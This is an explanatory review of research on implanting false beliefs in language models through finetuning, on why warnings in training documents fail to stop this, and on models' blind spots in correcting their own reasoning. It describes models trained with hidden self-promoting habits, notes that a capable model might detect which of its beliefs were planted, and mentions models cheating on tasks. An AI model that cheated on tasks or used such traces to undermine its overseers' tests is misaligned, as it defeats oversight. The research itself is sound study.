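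Sutradhar and Roger took this test from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who call the problem reality drift. They found the strongest drift in models trained to have hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. Copies of Qwen3-14B trained this way gave Harry Potter an average 55 per cent chance of being real, compared with 1 per cent before training. Adding a fixed marker to the start of each training document, as Slocum and colleagues did, removed much of the drift but weakened the habits.

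Nutter and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from when the training takes place. Most researchers plant beliefs in a finished model, which disturbs what it learned when its developers taught it to answer questions and follow instructions. Nutter and colleagues instead took the unfinished model, as it was before that teaching, and trained it on the false documents. They recorded how its weights changed and added the same changes to the finished model. They call this grafting. They tried it with five false claims in Qwen3-14B:

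| Scores out of 100 | Belief in the claims | General ability | Gap between real and invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| Trained after it was finished | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

The grafted models believed the claims somewhat less strongly, but they lost less than one point of general ability and about a third as much of their ability to tell what is real. The failure was therefore nearly confined to the planted claims. However, a high belief score doesn't show that a grafted belief would survive a hostile debate as well as the beliefs planted by Slocum and colleagues did.

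Nutter and colleagues also took a model that had not yet been taught to follow instructions, trained it on documents meant to give it a concern for animal welfare, and then did the instruction training themselves. The model came to treat the invented organisations in the documents as real, but its rate of belief in other invented things was only 5 points higher than a comparison model's. It solved 92 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, while a copy trained on similar documents after instruction training solved 3 per cent. Their instruction training was much shorter than a commercial developer's, so the result might not hold at full scale. Still, it suggests that the wider damage comes mostly from training on the documents after instruction training, and that a model can acquire a local error without that damage.

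The experiments give different results about which judgments change. In Sutradhar and Roger's test, belief in invented things rose and confidence in real ones held steady. But when Nutter and colleagues used a probe instead of a question, Qwen's average score for real things fell from 76 to 60 per cent, while the score for invented things rose only from 45 to 50. On the larger Llama model, the probe's scores for true statements also fell, while those for false ones hardly changed. Training of this kind fairly clearly makes models distinguish less sharply between real and unreal things, but it is unclear whether it makes them more gullible or less sure of what they know.

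### Believing a claim or going along with it

A model could conceivably assert a planted claim and act on it without believing it, as an actor playing a doctor does with claims about medicine. Researchers have therefore looked inside models as well as at their answers.

Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the planted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probes mostly classified the planted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. This may not indicate belief, because the probes gave much the same result for models that had received the claim only as an instruction, and those models often abandoned it when someone argued with them. The probes may detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, which role-playing would also affect.

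The researchers then tried a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in it and trained a probe to tell true statements from false, using the planted claims and some ordinary knowledge. In each run, they left one topic out of the probe's training and tested it on that topic. The probe caught most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

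Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding from the probe that the model secretly knew which claims were false. They found that the probe relied on signals connected with hypothetical situations and with how ordinary a statement was. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" far more often than normal web pages do, so the probe may have recognised their style rather than the model's doubts. Even so, the difference it detected is present in the network. They point out that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about the method might use such traces to work out which of its beliefs had been planted.

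Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a network's internal activity makes it more likely to produce, including words that never appear in its answer. At each point, they counted how many of the lens's ten highest-ranked words meant something like "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. For the original Qwen3-8B, the count averaged 0.534 just after a false claim in the prompt and 0.007 after a true one.

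Models trained on one false claim had an average count of 0.006 when they read that claim, so they reacted to it as the original model reacts to a truth. When they read false claims that the researchers had planted in other copies, the count was 0.324. This is some of the most direct evidence of a local failure in a language model, because the model still reacts to other false claims but not to the one it learned. That remaining reaction does seem weaker, since 0.324 is well below the original model's 0.534, so the failure may not be perfectly local.

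Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to make a single model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained it on documents about roughly a thousand claims, most of them false, with each document preceded by its claim in tags. This model's count for new false claims inside the tags was 0.013, almost the same as for true ones. But the count also fell on a separate set of plainly false statements without the tags, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3. Training on so many false claims had apparently weakened the model's reaction to falsehood in general, even outside the tags.

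The two researchers use "belief" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes. Their tagged model sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" said something before using it, so it may have been citing the claim without believing it. They reduced this by penalising any mention of the tags, including in the model's chain of thought, but acknowledge that the penalty might have taught the model to hide its source without believing the claim any more deeply. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, about nine in ten answers agreed with the tagged claim, but at most two in ten did so without citing the prompt.

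Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether the lens could predict which claims a model would give up. They told each model twice that it was wrong. The original Qwen3-8B still held the false claim after 0.6 per cent of these conversations, the tagged model after 47 per cent, and the version penalised for citing its source after 55 per cent. In the penalised version, claims that evoked more words for falsehood were less likely to survive, with a correlation of −0.37. The correlation was only 0.03 in the tagged model before the penalty, so the lens did not predict which claims that model would keep.

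## Why can a model reject a claim it reads and still learn it?

Sutradhar and Roger found that the original Qwen3-8B often acted on false claims in its prompt, but when it did, it almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. Copies that had learned a claim in training stated it as their own knowledge and were much harder to talk out of it. For a model to lose a false belief permanently, its judgement of what it reads has to affect what it stores, but in current language models the two are only loosely connected.

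### Two ways to predict a false sentence

A model evaluates text as it processes it. A mechanism called attention lets it draw on earlier parts of the text at every step, so a warning at the top of a page can affect how it processes each line below. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces part of this process, finding that when a prompt denies something, the parts of the network that would have supported the original answer draw less on the words of that answer. A warning or denial has these effects only when it is in the model's context.

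Training only makes a model better at predicting text. If a document contains a warning that everything in it is invented, followed by a statement that a lake is 300 metres deep, training on it raises the probability of "300" whether or not the model accepts the statement.

The model can raise that probability by learning either that documents with this warning put the depth at 300 metres or that the lake is 300 metres deep. Both make the document equally easy to predict. They give different results only when the warning is missing, such as when a user asks how deep the lake is. The documents contain no such case.

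### Ten thousand documents with warnings

Slocum and colleagues had noticed that disclaimers did little to stop models from believing planted claims. In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly and called the effect negation neglect. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents, added several sentences of warning before and after each document, and finetuned a separate copy of the model on them. They then asked each copy 50 questions, including some designed to catch a model that was only repeating the claim.

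These are the average belief rates for their largest model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion weights:

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in context | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

In training, the warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four percentage points, though the model mostly followed them when they were in its prompt. The two conditions aren't perfectly matched, since 10,000 documents would hardly fit in a prompt, but the model could clearly interpret the warnings.

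Belief rates were about as high when the researchers strengthened the warnings by putting a denial immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. In a smaller model from the same family, the belief rate rose from 12 per cent to over 97 per cent even when the documents described the claim as fictional or gave it a 3 per cent chance of being true. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 also showed negation neglect.

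Two changes did lower the belief rate. When the researchers added the true account, such as the name of the sprinter who really won, the rate was 39.9 per cent, and it stayed highest for more plausible claims. When they wrote new documents that put the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the rate was 0 per cent for one of the two claims tested and 7 per cent for the other.

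The 7 per cent belief rate was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is a dentist. The model denied this in open conversation but still tended to write "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. Thousands of sentences saying that he isn't a dentist had linked his name to dentistry. When the researchers stopped the model from learning to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent.

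The wording probably matters because it changes which words the model must predict. A model that believed Sheeran had won would be bad at predicting the words "did not win", so training pushes against the belief. A separate warning leaves the false sentence intact, and believing the claim helps the model predict that sentence.

### Why the warnings fail

Mayne and colleagues suspected that training favours solutions in which the model treats the claim as true, even when other solutions would fit the documents equally well. They tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained a model on the heavily annotated documents and on 150 questions about the claim, with answers from the original model that didn't endorse it. The model learned to predict the documents as well as it would have without the questions, but it still denied the eruption. A model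 can therefore learn to predict these documents without believing the claim.

In the second phase, the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents. The model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. So training can find a solution that treats the claim as false, but further training on the documents alone moves the model away from it. The researchers don't know where this bias comes from, and they call their explanation partial.

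*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) suggests that the warnings may fail simply because they are short compared with the documents, but this is hard to reconcile with the failure of denials placed around every relevant sentence. Another possibility is that models handle "not" badly. *Represented but misread* (2026) found some evidence of this in OLMo 2 and Apertus before they were finetuned to answer questions. Both models called nearly every negated statement false, and a probe trained on simple statements about cities and countries tracked whether the two belonged together and ignored the "not". Later finetuning fixed this. But Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged negated statements perfectly even before that finetuning, so trouble with negation is unlikely to explain the effect in Qwen's successors.

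In an informal experiment left out of their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the false claim in front of each document and didn't train the model to predict that paragraph. The model learned no belief in the claim, even though it trained on the whole document as usual. Presumably it could use the paragraph to predict the document, so it didn't need to store the claim in its weights. A warning such as "the events below never happened" doesn't help the model in this way, because it doesn't describe the events.

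Sutradhar and Roger trained their tagged model on documents arranged in the same way, and it learned to rely on the tags. When the tags contained new false claims, the model acted on them without citing them as its source in 65 per cent of simple tests after training on 100 claims, and in 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The original model did so in 9 per cent. Training can therefore make a model less likely to keep track of which claims came only from its prompt.

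One objection is that language models know Harry Potter is fiction, which they wouldn't if they believed whatever they trained on. Mayne and colleagues reply that the original training text also contains many documents that describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. In another informal test, they trained a model on a mixture in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it, with the denial in the same sentence as the claim. For the least plausible claims, the model's belief ended up near zero.

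One of the researchers also saw a model misattribute a claim from its training to fiction. After training on documents about a magnitude 9 earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023, Kimi K2.5 often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismissed it as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. The researcher later thought the training had been too light, so this may show only that the belief was weak.

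It is also unclear how far the result applies to a model's original training. Mayne and colleagues used low-rank finetuning, which freezes the existing weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Varying the size of that set made little difference, but they didn't train all the weights from scratch. Original training also mixes false claims with a vast amount of other text, which makes it more useful for a model to track where each claim appears.

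Models don't always neglect context, even in finetuning. The forum post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* compares negation neglect with a technique for discouraging AI models from cheating on tasks. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, hoping it will learn to cheat only with permission. This often works fairly well, though not completely. The post presents it as a puzzle that models learn to link cheating to permission but don't learn to link a claim to a warning.

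### Learning which sources to trust

People who have often caught a newspaper in errors believe less of what it prints. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports a weak version of this in how models learn.

In one experiment, researchers gave famous people made-up names and finetuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions of those names, such as "xyz" meaning Cleopatra, and on separate questions and answers that used only the made-up names. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which marked its source. Definitions from the reliable source always agreed with the answers, while those from the unreliable source never did.

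The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, this time without any questions. It later answered questions about the new names better when the definition had come from the reliable source. The second round of training didn't reward the model for treating the sources differently, so the first round must have changed how it learned.

The effect was small and was found using artificial data. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. On one test, the model learned even better from an unfamiliar source than from the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Still, this is evidence that a claim's source can affect how well a model learns it without anyone programming this in.

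It may also help explain why the Olympic warnings failed. In this experiment, the model could predict thousands of answers better by learning which source to trust. A warning that a document is false has no such track record unless the model has already trained on many documents in which similar warnings proved correct. Mayne and colleagues tried to create such a track record on a small scale, with mixed or negative results.

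### Facts that training leaves unconnected

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can usually also say who directed it. In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues showed that finetuned language models often couldn't. They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, and a model that had learned to describe a celebrity from the name could not give the name when shown the description. They called this the reversal curse.

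*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After finetuning, the model's accuracy on reversed questions was close to zero. With the entire dataset in its prompt instead, it got almost all of them right. Both conditions used the same data, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

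The reversal curse was weaker when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a system of 110 categories based on real animals and objects, and replaced the real words with nonsense words. After finetuning on articles about this system, the model did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts gave it another way to reach the answer. It still did better when given the articles in context instead.

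Models also have trouble combining two learned facts when they must answer immediately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models that an invented character, Russ, was married to Hay, and separately that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The four models they tested, including GPT-4o, could recall each fact. They answered well when allowed to reason in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

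One possible cause is the order in which a network looks up facts. A network processes text through a stack of layers, and it has to retrieve the fact about Russ's marriage in an earlier layer than the fact about Hay's birthplace. If order were the only problem, the models should get about half the questions right, because about half the pairs of facts would be in the right order by chance. When Balesni and colleagues forced one model to store the facts in the right order, it still failed.

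The models could answer immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one was a real fact from the model's original training. So the failure shows only that finetuning on separate documents often leaves facts unconnected, not that models can't combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Two contradictory beliefs learned this way could remain in a model's weights until the model writes one down in a chain of thought and this leads it to recall the other.

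Other experiments show that training alone can lead a model to connect separate facts. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues finetuned models only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. A model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and use this to answer further questions, such as what people eat there, although no training document had identified the city. These inferences were unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

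The two sets of results are compatible if, during training, a model makes the inferences that help it predict the training text. Treating the unnamed city as Paris makes every distance easier to predict, but knowing who directed Daphne Barrington's film doesn't help to predict sentences that begin with her name.

This gives Yudkowsky and Soares's flat-Earth argument some support that doesn't depend on reasoning. A model that represented the Earth as flat would be bad at predicting text about flight times, sunsets and many other things, so its original training should push it towards a round Earth even if it never reasoned about the question. But training wouldn't remove an error that made almost no text harder to predict. It could also make an error worse, as in Mayne's experiment, if the false belief made the documents easier to predict.

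### Training on the model's own conclusions

One way to connect judgement and learning is to have a model reason about new text, then train it on its conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked it to write what followed from each document combined with the others. Adding this writing to the finetuning data brought accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions close to that of a model with the documents in its prompt. On some other tests, the finetuned model did better than the prompted one.

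This spreads a fact to its consequences but doesn't check whether the fact is true. Deductive closure training, which Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds that check. The model writes statements that a document implies and others that contradict it, and estimates how likely each is to be true. The procedure then finetunes the model on the most probable set of mutually consistent statements. In their tests, this made models more accurate at judging factual claims.

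Deductive closure training comes close to the error correction that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since the model's own reasoning determines what it learns. But like any method that ranks beliefs by entrenchment, it can reinforce a false belief that is well entrenched. A model that knew a lot of astronomy and had one odd belief about the shape of the Earth would probably drop the odd belief, but Slocum and colleagues' cake model, which considered the correct oven temperature and rejected it, would probably become more confident in the wrong temperature.

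Penman reproduced negation neglect in Qwen3-8B, then compared two ways to make a warning that a text is false take effect during finetuning. In the first, in-context distillation, the model trains on the false documents and on questions about them. It learns to match the answers of a teacher, a copy of the model that has those documents in context, along with a note that they are fictional. This trains the teacher's judgement into the model's weights, but every new claim needs its own questions and teacher answers.

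The second remedy is a set of small networks that Penman calls Goggles. They alter each weight change before training applies it, so that the model learns a document's contents as fiction. Preparing them takes about 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they then work on documents they have never processed. Penman measured how often the trained model treated a planted claim as false:

| Training method | Sheeran's gold medal | Invented dentist |
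|---|---|---|
| False documents alone | 22% | 30% |
| False documents with warnings | 22% | 0% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% |
| Goggles | 94% | 76% |

The Goggles didn't noticeably lower the model's scores on two standard tests. They also worked on 50 invented subjects from many fields, where the model treated 94 per cent of the planted information as false, compared with 12 per cent after training with warnings. However, they have no effect if each training step changes the weights much less than it did when Penman prepared them. He tried them only with low-rank finetuning of one fairly small model.

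Neither remedy identifies which claims are false. Penman's teacher had to be told, and Penman chose which documents to pass through the Goggles. He solved the problem of storing a judgement, and a system could combine that solution with its own error detection if the detection was good enough.

### Whether a correction lasts until the next conversation

A correction made in conversation doesn't change the weights, so it lasts only if the software saves it. Many AI products save notes from one conversation and put them in the context of later ones. This avoids the reversal curse, because a model can reason far more flexibly about a note in its prompt than about a fact it learned by finetuning. *Latent learning* (2025) similarly suggests that recalling particular episodes lets both animals and AI systems find new uses for information they didn't need when they learned it. Rats exploring a maze,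 for example, seem to pick up information that they may need only later.

But a note helps only when the software retrieves it. If a user corrects a model's belief about baking temperatures, the note may appear when somebody asks for a cake recipe but not when somebody asks for code to control an oven. The old belief is still in the weights and will affect the code. Egan's friend, who knew about the power cut but still tried to turn on the computer, made the same kind of mistake.

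Saved notes can also preserve errors. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studied groups of AI agents that could talk to one another, keep private memories and search a shared web. One agent spread false claims drawn from a collection of 540. Across ten models, up to 96 per cent of agents accepted the claims in some conditions, and the false beliefs could persist after that agent left. The best countermeasures reduced the rate of false belief from 84.4 to 27.8 per cent, but none eliminated it. Refuting a specific claim worked better than general advice to be careful.

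A developer could instead train corrections into the weights, which researchers call continual learning when a system does it repeatedly after its original training. But a correction is usually one or two sentences, and *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes finetuning as a very inefficient way to learn from small amounts of text. It proposes having a model rewrite the text in many different forms before training on it. Researchers use roughly this method to plant false beliefs in models, and it should work for true ones too.

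The amounts of text are still modest. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) reports about two months of attempts to train a model to answer questions about documents without having them in its prompt, using collections of 1 to 99 documents. The hope is to eventually reach tens of thousands. Improving the example answers used in training, particularly their wordiness, helped most. On a collection of 15 documents, it raised scores by 28 points, more than any change to the model's design.

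Training on the original conversation would be simpler than rewriting it, but the transcript contains both the model's false statement and the user's objection. If negation neglect applies to conversations too, a user's reply like "what you just said is wrong" might do little to stop the model from learning its own mistake again. Giving the right answer would probably help more, and saying "the lake is not 300 metres deep" might help most.

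## Can language models correct mistakes in their own reasoning?

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that asking models to recheck their answers to reasoning problems, without telling them which answers were wrong, often didn't help and sometimes lowered their accuracy. Each model still had its own working in context, so the difficulty wasn't in storing it.

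Rechecking lowers accuracy when a model spoils more answers than it corrects. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right. When it rechecks them, it corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 7 of the 80 right ones, so it ends with 78 right. Its accuracy falls even though it is nearly three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

### What reinforcement learning changed

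Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. The model attempts many problems, and training makes whatever it did in its successful attempts more likely. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) mentions two such methods. SCoRe trains a model across several attempts at the same problem, and S²R trains a model to check and revise its work. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, learned mainly from rewards for right final answers. Training of this kind doesn't need a separate reward for rechecking, because a model that goes back over a wrong step gets more answers right.

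The resulting models, called reasoning models, write a long chain of thought full of words like "wait" and "alternatively" before answering. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted these words in public finetuning datasets. The typical example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two datasets that reasoning models had written.

A language model can write "wait" without finding a mistake in its reasoning. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections that reasoning models write after they reach their first candidate answer. These reflections mostly confirm that answer, and typically less than 2 per cent of them turn a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. But the 2 per cent figure leaves out any mistakes that a model fixed before it reached its first answer.

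*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) had models reconsider their answers. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32 to 41 per cent, because the models corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. On crosswords, they corrected 5,380 answers and got 5,004 wrong that had been right, so reconsidering barely helped. This is possibly because a model can redo a calculation, whereas thinking longer about a crossword clue may not supply a word it couldn't find the first time.

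A model can correct itself reactively, by going back when it runs into a contradiction or a failed check, or proactively, by questioning a step that shows no sign of being wrong. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that ordinary models hardly ever corrected themselves proactively, while reasoning models did so consistently. This gain is important because a reasoner with a false belief may go a long time without meeting an obvious contradiction.

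### The same mistake in two places

Tsui, an independent researcher, tested whether models that leave an error uncorrected lack the ability to correct it or just don't use that ability. He put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not the one in its own reply must have the necessary knowledge.

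He used three sets of problems. The first had 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second had 1,313 school mathematics problems, in which another model had inserted a mistake into the solution. The third had 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had made themselves.

Tsui measured the difference between the two conditions with a number he called the self-correction blind spot:

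blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model reaches the right answer. For example, a model's accuracy might be 80 per cent when the error is the user's and 28 per cent when the error is its own. Its blind spot is then 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, so on its own errors it fails to use about two-thirds of the ability it shows on the user's. A model that did equally well in both conditions would score zero.

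Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent. It corrected 99.7 per cent of the trivial errors when they came from a user, so it could clearly do sums such as 1 + 1, but it corrected only 42.7 per cent when they were in its own reply.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. This cut the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3 per cent. On school mathematics, their accuracy rose from 18 to 80 per cent. The word doesn't identify the error or supply the right answer, so the models must already have had most of what they needed to correct their mistakes.

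It is still a hint, though, because every answer in the test was wrong, so a model lost nothing by doubting all of them. In ordinary use, many of its answers would be right, and it would sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, as the models did 23,500 times when forced to reconsider their answers to mathematics problems.

Qwen3-14B is the clearest case of unused ability, because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing its weights. Averaged over the three sets, it recovered from its own errors 12 per cent of the time with reasoning off and 84 per cent with reasoning on. With reasoning off and "Wait" added, the rate was 87 per cent.

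To test whether the cause lay in training, Tsui finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. These are the shares of errors from which it recovered:

| Problems | Error in user's message, before and after finetuning | Error in its own reply, before and after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 80%, then 68% | 14%, then 62% |
| School mathematics | 65%, then 56% | 2%, then 36% |
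| Harder mathematics | 18%, then 30% | 2%, then 23% |

The blind spot shrank by an average of 76.0 per cent. Most of this came from the model getting better at correcting its own errors, though a small part came from it getting worse at correcting users on two of the three sets. More than 98 per cent of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general method of rechecking its work and applied it to mathematics it could already do.

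The blind spot may not depend on who made the error. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model can stop once its own reply has reached an answer and looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

A more serious limit is that Tsui wrote most of the errors into the models' replies himself. A model that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 would probably not have written 3. Its own errors tend to come from things it doesn't know or does badly, and it has the same weaknesses when it checks its work. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. He treats this as a lower bound on how many of their errors they could have caught, because a model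 may fail to correct a user's error even when it has the knowledge to do so. Even so, these rates are far below the roughly 80 per cent that the trivial questions might lead one to expect.

### Why models overlook their own errors

Tsui looked for the cause inside two small models. He measured the average difference between their internal activity when an error was the user's and when it was their own. When he shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the pattern for a user's error, the model recovered from 26 per cent of its own errors in school mathematics, up from 2 per cent. Adding "Wait" also helped but barely moved the activity in that direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger the same ability.

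*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of the cause, but its own formulas undermine it. A number ρ describes how much an error grows as the model writes, and the blind spot occurs when ρ is 1 or more. A word like "Wait" cures the blind spot if its effect is larger than (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ). But that threshold is zero or negative whenever there is a blind spot, so any word with any effect should cure it.

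In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) collected problems where a model had failed to correct an error planted in its own reasoning. They then repeated the wrong claim, labelled as coming from a user, a tool such as a calculator, or a stored memory, and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out a wrong sum in its own thoughts, but it did so 87 per cent of the time when the sum was labelled as a memory.

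Qwen2.5-72B improved by only 7 points when Chen and colleagues put the extra copy in the model's own thoughts, so the copy itself wasn't what helped. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it perform worse, perhaps because the warning cast doubt on all of them at once. Chen and colleagues think models have had plenty of practice responding to other people's claims and almost none treating their own sentences as claims they can reject.

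Each combination had only 30 problems, and the labels didn't significantly change how often the final answer was right. The models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the wrong claim, so the label mostly affected whether they pointed out the error. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-72B gave a wrong claim as its final answer about 83 per cent of the time when the claim was in its own thoughts, and at most 3 per cent of the time when it came from elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the silent recalculation in the first test.

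Other work suggests that models do give extra weight to arguments attributed to them. *Who Flips?* (2026) showed seven models an argument against their answer, sometimes with a note that the model had produced it. All seven changed their answers more often with the note, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

### Starting a fresh session

A model might review its work better in a new conversation, where nothing marks the work as its own, if its earlier words interfere with its review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which is high only if a review finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

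| Type of review | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions too | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session clearly beat reviewing twice in the original session, but it did not clearly beat reviewing once there. Repeating the review seems to have been the problem, since the second review mostly added false alarms. In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the fresh session beat all the alternatives. He withdrew that claim after finding he couldn't verify the records from one run, which he then excluded. He also can't confirm that the remaining records are unedited.

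All the scores are low. Some of what Song counted as false alarms may have been real faults that he hadn't planted, which would make every type of review look worse than it was. But even the fresh session found only 27 per cent of the planted errors, so bias towards its own work is not the reviewer's biggest problem.

### Reasoning back to where it started

A model can also fail to correct itself because it uses its reasoning to defend its first impression. This is hard to detect in a single case, because the first impression may be right. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for detecting it across many cases without knowing the right answers.

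A juror who is 60 per cent sure that the defendant is guilty, but has good grounds to expect to be 70 per cent sure after the last witness, should be 70 per cent sure already. A rational person may change her mind a great deal, but she can't predict in which direction. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

To apply this to a model, the researchers record how strongly it believes something before and after a step of reasoning, over a large number of questions. They then fit a straight line:

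change in belief = slope × starting belief + constant

The slope is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that the model's beliefs tend to drift further towards the side they started on. With a slope of 0.1, the model's confidence in a claim it was initially 90 per cent sure of will gain, on average, 8 percentage points more than its confidence in a claim it was initially 10 per cent sure of.

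A study by He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. Another model read their reasoning and rated their confidence in each claim. With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The slopes averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each slope measures a single step, so the drift can add up over a long chain of thought.

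Asking the models to think critically barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 to 0.072. Having a model debate a copy of itself removed any significant drift in forecasting, but not in judgments about papers. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group with extensive reinforcement training for reasoning, also had positive slopes in all three subjects, though He and colleagues didn't study such models systematically.

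A positive slope isn't always a fault. A model might open cautiously even though it has already settled on an answer, so its confidence would appear to grow as it explains itself. It might also start out less confident than it should be and rightly become more so. But errors in rating the model's starting belief would tend to hide a drift, because a first rating that is too high makes the next change look like a fall.

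Accuracy helps settle which explanation is right. In forecasting, setups with steeper slopes made worse predictions. The models did slightly better than someone who answers 50 per cent to every question when the slope was zero, and worse when it was 0.04. This suggests the drift in forecasting is a real failure, although a third factor could cause both the drift and the bad forecasts. For research papers, He and colleagues found no such link, possibly because decisions about papers are unreliable.

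*DERELAB* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a test of everyday reasoning with exceptions. Models were better at taking in new information that agreed with their current conclusion than information that counted against it. Both results resemble confirmation bias in people, which intelligence doesn't reliably prevent either.

### Harder problems and newer models

Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors more often than a user's. When Chen and colleagues tried a few of their problems on DeepSeek-R1, it pointed out the planted error every time, whatever the label. The models could easily recognise these errors, however, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning has solved the problem.

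In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems of varying difficulty that a model had solved, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small model without reasoning training, then gave a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the alterations changed numbers in the mathematics but statements in the other two tests. But when they changed numbers in harder arithmetic, the error rate was 64.5 per cent.

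On school mathematics, Gemma nearly always ignored the altered step and reached the right answer without comment, presumably because it could solve the problem without that step. On hard problems, where it relied on what it had written and most needed to correct errors, an error was more likely to lead to a wrong answer. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was less likely to be misled on both kinds of problem.

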